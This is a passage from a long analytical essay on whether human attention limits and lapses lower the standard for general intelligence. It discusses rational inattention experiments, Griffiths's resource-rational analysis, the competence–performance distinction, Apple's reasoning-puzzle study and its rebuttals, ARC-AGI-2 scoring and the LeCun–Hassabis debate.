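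These numbers seem to lend some support to the argument from human limits. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The human genome adds at most about 0.8 gigabytes. On these assumptions, everything that distinguishes an educated adult from a blank brain would fit on an ordinary memory stick, which doesn't sound like much for an engineer to reproduce.

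The calculation assumes that people absorb almost nothing unconsciously. Zheng and Meister defend this with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The stripes changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex, but the change in the angles they saw amounted to only about 2 bits. One example can't show that the same holds for everything a child picks up. Even if the total is right, a program of only 5 gigabytes can be very hard to find. On Squark's exponential conjecture, it would be far beyond the reach of a plain search.

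The brain's hardware also gives little reason to think that a slow mind is a simple one. Zheng and Meister estimate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies. They speculate that it needs so many to switch between small tasks, each with its own inputs and movements. Making tea takes about 45 such tasks. If they are right, even slow decisions depend on a lot of machinery for working out what to do next, and an engineer who wanted to match human ability would need to build some equivalent.

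### When attention has a price

So far, the limit has been something that people run into. Economists have developed a theory in which people partly choose it. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled a person whose actions can depend on the world only through a channel of limited capacity, like a phone line that carries so many bits per second and no more. Later versions often replace the fixed capacity with a price. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017), for example, a person chooses how much to learn so as to maximise

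expected payoff − λ × (bits of information acquired),

where λ, the Greek letter lambda, is the cost of one bit. The cost need not be money. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes it, for a manager, as the value of the other things the same attention could have gone to.

Suppose a clerk has to decide whether an invoice is correct. Half of all invoices are wrong, and he earns 10 for a right verdict and nothing for a wrong one. Each bit of information he acquires reduces his payoff by 5, so λ = 5. If he guesses, he earns 5 on average. If he checks until he is certain, he acquires one bit and is left with 10 − 5 = 5, the same as guessing.

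He does better by checking a little. Let q be the probability that his verdict is right. To reach that accuracy he needs 1 − H(q) bits, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

is the uncertainty that remains. He therefore maximises 10q − λ[1 − H(q)]. At the maximum, a little more accuracy brings in exactly as much as it costs, which gives

log₂(q / (1 − q)) = 10 / λ.

With λ = 5, the right-hand side is 2, so the odds of a right verdict are 4 to 1 and q is 0.80. The clerk acquires about 0.28 bits of information, and subtracting 1.39 for it leaves an expected payoff of 6.61. If the payoff for a right verdict doubles to 20, the right-hand side becomes 4, the odds rise to 16 to 1, and q is about 0.94.

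The same clerk errs 20% of the time when the stakes are low and 6% when they are high, so his error rate alone doesn't reveal the limit of his ability. We also can't use it to distinguish him from a colleague who finds attention twice as effortful and is paid twice as much, because accuracy depends only on the ratio of the payoff to the effort attention requires.

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) tested whether real people behave like the clerk. People in a New York laboratory saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and were asked whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls, but very few did. In one experiment, 52 people answered 200 such questions for points that gave them a chance of winning $40. They were right 67% of the time when a correct answer was worth 5 points and 75% of the time when it was worth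 95.

Participants did pay more attention when the reward was higher, as the theory predicts, but the increase was much smaller than the formula implies. When fitted to the accuracy at 5 points, the formula predicts less than one error in half a million answers at 95 points. Part of the gap may come from averaging, because some people were nearly always right whatever the reward and others were close to guessing throughout. But when Dean and Neligh compared each person's accuracy at different rewards, they found that it had risen significantly less than the formula predicts in 66 of 221 cases, and more in only 8.

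So the jump from 80% to 94% in the clerk's example is too large to be realistic. But the experiment supports the more important point, perhaps better than the formula does, that mistakes don't prove inability. Even at the highest reward, people got a quarter of the answers wrong in a task that required only counting to 100, and it would be absurd to conclude that they couldn't tell 49 from 51. Only one question in the session counted for payment, so a correct answer was worth about 19 cents on average.

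### When higher stakes don't help

People make some errors even when they have a strong incentive to answer correctly. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on problems that people often get wrong. In one, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The students had to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. It is about 8%, because healthy women are so much more numerous that most positive results are theirs. People usually guess far too high.

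Some students could earn up to $1.30 and others up to $130, which was more than a typical month's income for them. The larger sum made students spend about 40% longer on the problems but hardly improved their answers. Error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%, depending on the task. The only clear improvement was a small one on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Economists and students trained in the field had predicted that raising the stakes that much would improve performance by about 25%.

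This is better evidence for a real limit than anything in the experiment with the balls, because the students had a reason to try and did try. But Enke and colleagues suggest that people lack the conceptual skill to solve some of these problems, so the limit may not be one of attention. Such skills can be taught. For example, a student can learn to imagine 1,000 women, of whom 8 have cancer and test positive and 95 are healthy but also test positive. The student then needs to keep only those two numbers in mind.

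Attention is limited, but it is hard to infer its limits from people's mistakes. Anyone who argues that the human standard is low because people make many errors has to show that people still make those errors when they have a reason to avoid them, enough time, pencil and paper, and some training.

### Griffiths on useful limits

Rational inattention puts a price on information. Thinking has a price too, even when all the facts are on the table. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which explains how people think by asking what would be the best use of a limited capacity for computation. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, writes the problem as choosing the computation c that maximises

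maxₐ E_c[u(x)] − cost(c).

The first term is the payoff the person expects from the best available action a, given what the computation has revealed about its outcome x. Someone with a budget of 5,000 who wants to buy 47 chairs at 86 each can round the sum to 50 × 90 = 4,500, see that the chairs are within budget, and stop. The estimate is more than 400 too high, but the decision is right, and multiplying exactly would have been wasted effort. Griffiths thinks that making do with limited resources in this way resolves a paradox: psychologists see people as error-prone, while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problem they can solve.

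He then connects familiar features of human thought with three limits, the first of which is limited time. A person gets less than a million hours of experience, and someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have died before seeing that many. People therefore have to learn from little data, which they can do only if they start with good inductive biases. An inductive bias is anything apart from the data that inclines a learner towards some conclusions over others.

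Limited computation makes people break problems into parts. Mathematicians have shown that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure and would fill an enormous lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that have intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and fit into a short booklet.

Human communication is also limited, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths sees language, teaching, writing and scientific journals partly as ways around this limit. An AI system does not need these tools to pass on what it has learned, because engineers can copy the system.

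In the argument from human limits, these restrictions are defects that lower the standard for general intelligence. Griffiths's account suggests an objection. If scarcity forced people to look for abstractions, learn from a few examples and share what they know, the limits may have helped make human intelligence general. A machine without them might never acquire the habits they produced. Griffiths expects such systems to lack some human traits, such as forming subgoals, but he calls them intelligent in a different way and doesn't say they would be less general.

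The objection has an obvious weakness because all vertebrates share these limits, as Griffiths's own paper says. A chimpanzee also has a short life and a single brain that it can't copy, but it doesn't do algebra. Limits alone therefore can't produce general intelligence, and at most they help a brain that already has something else. They can also hinder it, since a shortcut is often the easiest thing for a limited mind to learn. This may be why so many of Hanson's students babbled.

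### Starting small

In *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman tested whether a limit can help a learner. He trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences had clauses inside them, as in "the dogs that the boy sees run", so the network had to connect "run" with "dogs" across the words in between. The network failed when Elman gave it the full mix of simple and complex sentences from the start.

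Elman's network succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. More surprisingly, it also succeeded on the full mixture when he restricted its memory. At first he erased the network's record of earlier words every three or four words, and then he slowly lengthened the interval. The network could initially learn only from short stretches of text, but this seemed to prepare it for longer ones. Elman suggested that children's limited memory might help them learn language in the same way.

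Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) trained similar networks on similar languages and could not reproduce Elman's result, which would otherwise be the best experimental support for the idea that limits help produce ability. Their networks learned well from the full language. Holding back the complex sentences often made the results worse, and this disadvantage was clearer when the language was more like English in restricting which nouns can go with which verbs. Elman's finding seems to have depended on the details of how he trained his network.

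Experiments with small networks and artificial grammars can't settle what happened in human evolution or happens in childhood. But the failure removes the clearest demonstration that a short memory helps a learner.

### Would a machine without limits be less general?

AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, gives reason to doubt that resources alone will produce generality. It had the equivalent of many human lifetimes of practice but could play only Go. Nothing in its training favored ideas that would carry over to another problem.

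GPT-3 is a counterexample, because it didn't have to learn from little data and could still pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Griffiths estimates that it learned from as much text as someone could speak in 5,000 years without a break. GPT-3 and AlphaGo both had far more data than any person. Variety seems to be the difference that matters, since AlphaGo practised only Go, while GPT-3 was trained to predict text about almost everything.

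Engineers can also create the pressure on purpose. In metalearning, or learning to learn, a program faces many tasks and gets only a little data for each. One popular method looks for starting weights θ, the network's internal numbers before it sees a task, that minimise

Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ).

Lₜ is the error on task t, φₜ is the set of weights after one small step of learning on that task, and α is the step size. The method rewards a θ that becomes good at the tasks quickly rather than one that is already good at them, so the program has to find what the tasks have in common. Griffiths compares this to evolution, which, over a vast number of lives, adjusted what people are born with so that each person could learn fast.

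That comparison weakens the objection further. If evolution did the equivalent of training on much more data, then humans can learn from little data only because their ancestors had a lot, and a machine that needs an enormous amount of text before it can learn quickly is more like them than it appears. A machine without human limits would lack the pressure towards generality if its makers trained it on one narrow task, but its extra memory and data should mostly help if they train it on a wide range of tasks.

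## General intelligence as a momentary state or a standing ability

Someone who reaches the bottom of a page without having followed it can usually reread it and understand. The title of Constantin's essay implies that this person stops being a general intelligence while skimming and becomes one again on the second reading. A reader objected in the comments that this is a category error, because "not concentrating" describes a passing state, while being a general intelligence is a matter of overall capacity. Setting aside unusual cases such as brain injury, the reader argued that people drift in and out of concentration without warning, sometimes for a reason, such as noticing that a sentence made no sense, and sometimes for none.

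The title could mean only that people don't use general intelligence while they skim. That may well be true, and the eye-tracking experiments support it to a degree. But it doesn't lower the standard for a machine, because matching people means matching what they are able to do. The argument from human limits works only if skimmers lack the ability, and their skimming doesn't show that they lack it.

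### Three people who are not concentrating

A mathematician can't prove theorems while she is asleep, but she still has the ability to do mathematics, because she can prove them as well as before once she wakes up. Sleep is a far more complete loss of concentration than skimming, so if people lost their general intelligence when they skimmed, they would also lose it every night and regain it every morning without learning anything. It makes more sense to define the mathematician's ability by what she does when she is awake and trying.

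A tired driver is closer to Constantin's skimmers. He has been on autopilot for half an hour when a lorry ahead sheds a load of planks. He brakes, which takes little more than a trained reflex. Then he realises that the car behind can't see the planks, puts on his hazard lights, looks for a way round and decides who to ring. He has probably never faced this combination of problems before, and he learned nothing in the last minute that would explain why he can now deal with it. So he had general intelligence while he was on autopilot, and part of his mind must have been monitoring for a reason to use it. GPT-2, by contrast, had no more careful way of reading to switch to when its text stopped making sense. The momentary state still matters on the road, since a driver who comes to his senses two seconds too late can't use his ability in time.

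The objection that a person would manage if she concentrated doesn't apply to someone who can never concentrate, for instance after a severe brain injury. Her momentary state is the same as her standing ability. It doesn't follow that she lacks general intelligence, since she may still learn a wide range of tasks through habit and repetition, though someone would have to find out which. GPT-2 resembles her more than it resembles the driver, because it could behave like him while he was on autopilot but couldn't start concentrating as he could.

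### What a system can do and what it does

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s to separate a speaker's knowledge of a language from the slips and memory limits that affect speech. For example, a tired English speaker who says "the keys is on the table" still knows English grammar.

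The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argues that when a machine fails at something people can do, it may lack the underlying capacity, or a superficial obstacle may have kept it from showing it. He recommends "species-fair" comparisons, in which both sides work under similar restrictions or each gets a version of the task that suits it.

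Andrew Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2022) identifies an unfair comparison between language models and people. Earlier research had suggested that models are less reliable than people at handling nested clauses, as in "The actors that the critic near the windows admires are tired", where "are" has to agree with "actors" across two other nouns. But the people had received instructions and training for the task, and the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt that contained less than the people's training had, they did better than the people, even on more deeply nested sentences. He also reanalysed the human data and found signs that people might have started out no better than chance on the hardest structures.

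In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) warn that researchers tend to judge machines by human habits. They may overlook an obstacle that hinders a model but wouldn't hinder a person, and mistake the failure for incompetence. They may also deny that a model is competent because it reaches correct answers by a method that people don't use.

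The distinction between ability and performance applies to machines as well as people. If we excuse someone who skimmed a page because she could have read it carefully, we also have to ask whether a model that failed could have succeeded with a better prompt. But any failure can be excused as a performance error, so the claim needs evidence that the system could have done better.

### Slips that add up

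Small differences in performance can look like large differences in competence. Suppose a task has n steps, a worker gets each step wrong with probability e, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. If the worker checks every step and catches and corrects a share c of the errors, and the errors are independent, the chance of success is

P = [1 − e(1 − c)]ⁿ.

With 100 steps, a 1% error rate per step and no checking, the probability P of finishing without an uncorrected error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If checking catches nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1%, and P rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Two bookkeepers who are equally good at each entry could get these results if one checks her work and the other doesn't check his. Someone who saw only the finished accounts might conclude that the second bookkeeper doesn't understand bookkeeping.

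If he can check the entries but was tired, he has the ability, like the driver. If he can't recognise a wrong entry however long he looks at it, he lacks an ability that she has.

An outside procedure can also catch a system's errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a procedure that asks a language model for the same step several times, throws out answers with warning signs, and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle that takes just over a million steps with 20 disks. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time at each step, its errors are independent, and its wrong answers all agree with one another, which is the worst case for a vote. Then the odds that the vote picks the right answer are 99ᵏ to 1. With k = 4, the odds are about 96 million to 1, enough to finish the 20-disk puzzle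 without an error about 99% of the time. Without voting, the same model would have almost no chance of finishing even a 10-disk puzzle without an error.

Voting can remove only random slips. At a step that the model usually gets wrong, more votes just make the wrong answer more certain.

### How to tell a lapse from a missing ability

The simplest way to tell a momentary lapse from a missing ability is to ask again. Constantin's acquaintances found nothing odd in the GPT-2 samples, but nobody seems to have shown them the two sentences about the unicorns' horns and asked whether they fit together. If they had then seen the problem at once, their earlier failure would have been a lapse, or at worst poor skill at looking for errors. The tester has to avoid giving the answer away and has to question some correct answers too, because otherwise a person or model that gives in whenever someone expresses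 doubt will seem good at correcting itself.

The pattern of errors can also help show whether a person lacks an ability or has only slipped. Slips are scattered, so the same person may get 7 × 8 right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will answer 26 for 52 − 38, and anyone who knows his method can predict his next mistake. But people also quite predictably answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's, so a regular pattern doesn't prove that an ability is missing.

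Incentives are a limited test of ability. An error that persists at high stakes, as most did among the students in Nairobi, may come from a missing ability or just from the wrong approach. Money doesn't motivate a model, but researchers can give it more room to reason, or tell it to write out every step, and see whether the errors go away.

### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple gave some of these tests to large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, chosen because the researchers could adjust their difficulty. The results started a long dispute.

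In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as well. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own agent is there. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move, and each model tried each puzzle size 25 times.

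The reasoning models beat ordinary language models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to about zero beyond a certain puzzle size. For example, the reasoning version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks almost every time, but with 8 or more disks, hardly any of the solutions it tried were right.

A constant error rate per move can't explain such a steep fall. If the model solved 97% of the 5-disk puzzles, the same error rate would give it 78% with 8 disks. Even if its true rate with 5 disks was only 90%, it should have solved 42% with 8. Errors must therefore have been more frequent in the longer puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles, suggests that this may be because errors compound with every added disk and accuracy collapses once the solution is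 longer than the model can keep track of. Such a limit would be similar to bounded attention in humans.

Other results bear on whether the models lapsed or lacked an ability. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models did no better, although following an algorithm should be easier than devising one. Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10 disks. If slips came at a fixed rate per move, the first one should come equally early, on average, whatever the number of disks. And as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room to write more.

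Shojaee and colleagues see this as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning. In a person, it would look like giving up. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) favours a similar explanation, in which a model puts less effort into a task when it "predicts" that the task is probably beyond it. The blogger Sean Goedecke, quoted by Dubach in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, found in his own tests that models decide early on that hundreds of steps are too many and don't start. He thinks the puzzle tests whether a model can work through the algorithm when there are 8 disks, but with 10 it tests whether the model can find a way to avoid doing so.

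It is hard to tell whether someone who gives up on a task is unable to do it. A student who abandons a long sum may be able to finish it, but the teacher has little reason to believe this if the student abandons every long sum, whatever reward the teacher offers.

### Did the models have room to answer?

Lawsen (2025) meant *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the most popular reply to Apple's paper, as a joke and had an AI model, Claude Opus, write most of it. Hongsup Shin (2025) cited it as real research in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a journal club post with the same title as Apple's paper, and had to publish a correction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, pointed to mathematical errors in Lawsen's reply in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

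Lawsen meant his reply as a joke, but he is right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. This flaw in the experiment doesn't affect the version with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude failed that version too, making valid moves only until about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that such puzzles were rare in its training data. A system that gets through 100 moves of a famous puzzle and 4 of an obscure one looks more like Hanson's students, who had learned which answers go with which questions, than like a tired expert.

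Lawsen's main complaint is that the models had to write too much. He quotes one that cut short a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". But he estimates that each move takes about ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so the 255 moves for 8 disks would need about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun with up to 8 disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached. Lack of space might explain failures with 13 disks or more, but it can't explain the failures with 8.

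Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and he reports very high accuracy, though he ran few trials. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, objects that a model can retrieve such code from the web without understanding it. He says a teacher who sets an integral wants to know whether the student understands integration, which an answer from mathematical software wouldn't show. The objection is fair, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi are very common. But if a model can write the program and still fails when the algorithm is in its prompt, it fails because it can't, or doesn't, carry out the method for hundreds of moves, not because it lacks a method.

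### "People fail too"

Another common reply was that people would fail these puzzles too, which is easy to believe. Someone who writes out the moves for 8 disks without checking them, with a 1% chance of error on each move, has about an 8% chance of finishing without a mistake. With 10 disks, the chance is about 3 in 100,000.

The reply is older than Apple's paper. When Marcus published a list of questions that GPT had answered foolishly, the blog post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* responded by putting the same questions to a five-year-old. The post argues that people have messy patterns of thought rather than a neat internal model of the world that language models lack. When these patterns work well, they come close to such a model. If so, people don't have a flawless underlying ability that their mistakes conceal, and they differ from machines in how often, and on how many kinds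 of question, messy patterns produce the right answer. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluation organisation METR made a related point about Apple's paper, saying that the choice between real thinking and rote memorisation leaves out the middle ground where both people and machines reason.

Marcus agrees that people have trouble with long problems but denies that this excuses a machine. Cars have more stamina than people, calculators don't make mistakes in arithmetic, and conventional programs already solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he adds that people often fail for lack of memory, and that language models, which have gigabytes of it, "shouldn't have the same excuse".

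He is right that people shouldn't rely on these models to run an algorithm, since nobody would buy a calculator that made as many mistakes as a clerk. But he also expects AGI to improve on people, which is a higher standard than general intelligence at about the human level. A test can't show that machines lack something people have if most people would fail it under the same conditions. The point about memory is also weaker than it sounds, because gigabytes of storage help a model only if it can use them to keep track of the disks.

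Most people would choose to solve the puzzle with a physical set. A patient person can solve 8 disks that way in about a quarter of an hour, because the pegs show where every disk is. The models Apple tested had to keep track of the disks in text. The procedure that completed a million steps avoided much of this difficulty by including the current position in each request to the model. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also describes an experiment in which models worked through the puzzle a few moves at a time and still stumbled at around 8 disks.

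So the fact that people fail too answers the claim that failing one long puzzle shows machines differ in kind from people, but it doesn't show that machines have whatever ability people use when they get out a wooden set of the puzzle, slow down and check their work.

### General intelligence as all or nothing

The central claim of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the difficulty of making advanced AI pursue the right goals, is that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, although a standing ability could come in degrees. The essay compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Some very simple sets of rules qualify, and a set that falls just short cannot be made Turing-complete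 by running it faster.

On this view, general intelligence is a component of the mind that can work out how to act in an unfamiliar setting from knowing how that setting works, without much trial and error. In the discussion below the essay, its author imagines someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and gets an hour to think. By the end, that person will realise that the centre square is a good choice and will easily beat an opponent who moves at random.

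One line in the essay, "individual humans are not generally intelligent when they're not concentrating," resembles Constantin's claim, but it comes in a list of ways in which minds that all have the component can differ. They differ in how much computing power they give it, how often they use it, and how easily instincts overrule it. A person who isn't concentrating has the component but isn't using it. When a reader asked whether any humans have general intelligence in this sense, the author answered that practically all of them do. Despite the wording of that line, the author's position agrees with that of the reader who accused Constantin of a category error.

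If the view is right, a machine that matches people on autopilot tells us very little about how near AGI is. People on autopilot rely on habits and learned rules of thumb, and a machine could accumulate better and better ones without ever acquiring the component. According to the essay, language models had done this. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can add 3 to it and get 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that string used as a variable. The essay's explanation is that the model has a ready-made template with a slot for a variable's name, and above it a huge tree of more abstract templates for solving equations and for mathematical reasoning in general. On this account, the model can fill the slots but can't make new templates. This judgement predates the reasoning models that Apple tested.

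This view doesn't imply that AGI is far away. The author argues that below superhuman levels, a system's behaviour makes it very hard to tell whether it has the component, and that a system in which the component took hold could improve abruptly. A forecaster who accepts this should treat autopilot performance as weak evidence that AGI is either near or far. The difficulty of detecting the component also makes the view hard to test. If a model learns a new game, a defender can always reply that the game was a blend of games it already knew. The author names one achievement that would settle the matter, inventing a new field of science on the spot, but most people couldn't do that either.

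Readers of the essay criticized the analogy with Turing-completeness. One pointed out that very simple machines can be Turing-complete and that general-purpose computers became so decades ago. Since then, progress has come from more memory and better programs. If general intelligence is similar, machines may already have the essential component and need only better programs to run on it. The author replied that no animal seems to think in a way that people can't understand, which suggests that humans have something other species lack. The reader instead credited language and culture, which let people pool what they learn over many generations. Another reader accepted that universality might be all or nothing but expected the underlying skills to grow gradually, so a machine could become universal without any dramatic change.

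*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that it is a single capacity. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. On this account, matching people on autopilot covers part of the range but doesn't show how much is left, because skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another.

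### Which people set the standard?

Even people who are trying get different scores, so someone has to decide whose score a machine must match. One example is *ARC-AGI-2*, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet and colleagues published in 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Test-takers averaged 60%, but every task was solved by at least two people.

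A machine that scored 75% would therefore be above the human level if the standard is the average test-taker's score, but well below it if the standard is the share of problems that at least one person has solved.

Much of the gap is simple arithmetic. Suppose nine people try each puzzle, and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that at least two succeed is

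1 − 0.4⁹ − 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.996.

A group of average people who each fail four puzzles in ten would look almost perfect if their successes were pooled. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so the pooled score would be lower on the hard ones, but pooling will always raise the score.

Neither standard measures what one person is able to do. The 60% is too low to the extent that people misread a grid or gave up on a puzzle they could have solved. The 100% is probably too high, because perhaps no one could solve every puzzle, however long they tried. Researchers could get closer to measuring individual ability by giving each test-taker more time and another chance to check their answers, and giving the machine the same. They face a similar choice when they measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long skilled people take to do them.

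The argument from human limits seems strongest when it judges people by their average score, which includes their lapses. That may be the right comparison for an employer choosing between a person and a machine for routine work, since the employer pays for what workers do day to day. But the average sets too low a standard for general intelligence, because people keep abilities they aren't using at the moment, as a mathematician does while asleep.

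## Whether people are general even when they concentrate

A mathematician who is awake and trying shows whatever general intelligence people have, but researchers disagree about how much that is. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about it publicly in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

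LeCun had held this view for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he said that Meta's researchers disliked the term AGI for this reason and called their goal Advanced Machine Intelligence instead. His view matters to the argument from human limits because it is a claim about what people can do, as well as an objection to a name. If he is right, even attentive people with pencil and paper set a lower standard than the word "general" suggests.

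### What chess shows about people

LeCun's example was chess, at which he said "we suck". He blames our slow search and lack of memory. One way to choose a move is to look at every continuation to a certain depth before looking any deeper. If each position offers 32 legal moves, there are 1,024 continuations after two turns and more than a million after four. A computer can store them all and search them quickly. A person can keep only about four chunks in mind, and so has to pick a few promising lines and ignore the rest.

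Hassabis answered that it is amazing people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He granted that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, may not play perfectly, because he has finite memory and limited time for each move.

LeCun and Hassabis could both be right, because LeCun is talking about how well people play chess and Hassabis about the range of things they can learn. General intelligence depends mostly on that range. Someone who loses every game to a chess program on her phone may still have learned the rules in an afternoon, and she could also learn bridge or how to drive a forklift.

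But the invention of chess is weaker evidence than Hassabis suggests. Players developed the game over centuries, and no single engineer could design a 747, so these achievements show what people can do when they share and record their ideas. People also tend to keep the games that suit human minds, so the surviving games don't show how people cope with problems that weren't made for them. Science is a better example because the things it studies, such as atoms, weren't designed to be understood.

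### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis's main argument was theoretical. He wrote that a general system can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He thinks that both human brains and foundation models are approximately such systems. Foundation models are large AI models that companies train on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

The idea that people are general when they concentrate has some basis, since a patient person with unlimited paper can carry out any computer program one instruction at a time, including a chess program that beats Carlsen. But if the program examines a million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, one second of the program's search would take the person almost two years without sleep.

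Following a program is also much easier than learning, since even very simple machines can be Turing-complete. Turing's mathematics implies that for every computable task there is a program that a brain with enough paper could follow, but not that the brain could find that program from examples in any reasonable time. Hassabis's claim about learning therefore needs evidence of how people learn, which the comparison with Turing machines can't provide.

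### A tiny sliver of possible problems

LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They reject two notions of human generality. The first is that the average educated adult is general because they can do many broadly useful things, such as planning, walking, handling objects and thinking abstractly. The second is that people are general because they can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They call both notions circular, because both define generality by what people do and then use people as the model of it.

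They argue against the first notion by asking the average adult to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Against the second, they cite Carlsen, who is as well adapted to chess as people get but plays far worse than programs that aren't especially hard to write. They think he is good at chess only compared with other people. They add that some animals do things that people can't do well, such as navigating by echolocation.

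Expecting a general intelligence to play grandmaster chess means expecting it to excel at everything, which is different from being general. A family doctor can't perform heart surgery, but she handles a wider range of complaints than the surgeon does. Carlsen's losses to computers are a better argument, since they show that human adaptation has a limit. But chess is a poor example of people adapting only to tasks they evolved for, because people didn't evolve to play it. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is close to what most people mean by general intelligence.

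They also answer Hassabis, whom Elon Musk had publicly supported. In their view, even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, finite memory, time and attention let people handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They think people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

Arithmetic supports the claim about the sliver. A form with 40 yes-or-no questions can be filled in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion. An arbitrary rule for accepting applicants needs a separate yes-or-no decision for each. Someone who took in 10 bits per second, the rate that Zheng and Meister estimated, would need about 3,500 years to read all the decisions once.

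Machines have the same problem, since with 100 questions the list of verdicts would not fit on all the computers in the world. Almost all of the possible rules are as patternless as a long series of coin tosses, so nobody has a reason to learn them. An exception is "Accept anyone who answered yes to at least 30 questions", which a clerk can learn in a minute. The share of all possible problems that people can solve is therefore a very poor measure of their intelligence. The share they can solve of the problems that have some pattern would be more useful.

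Some patterned problems do seem to be blind spots. Suppose the rule is to accept an applicant if the number of yes answers to a certain 20 of the 40 questions is odd. A program designed to look for rules of this kind could identify the 20 questions from about 50 sample forms in a fraction of a second. A person who looked through the same forms would probably see no pattern, but one who knew what kind of rule to look for, and knew some algebra, could find the answer on paper in a few tedious days. The unaided mind has this blind spot, but people have partly worked around it with mathematics, as they worked around their inability to echolocate by building sonar.

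### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is about search. Imagine someone who looks for the highest point in a landscape by measuring the height of one spot after another. Let d be the list of heights after m different spots. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

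Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

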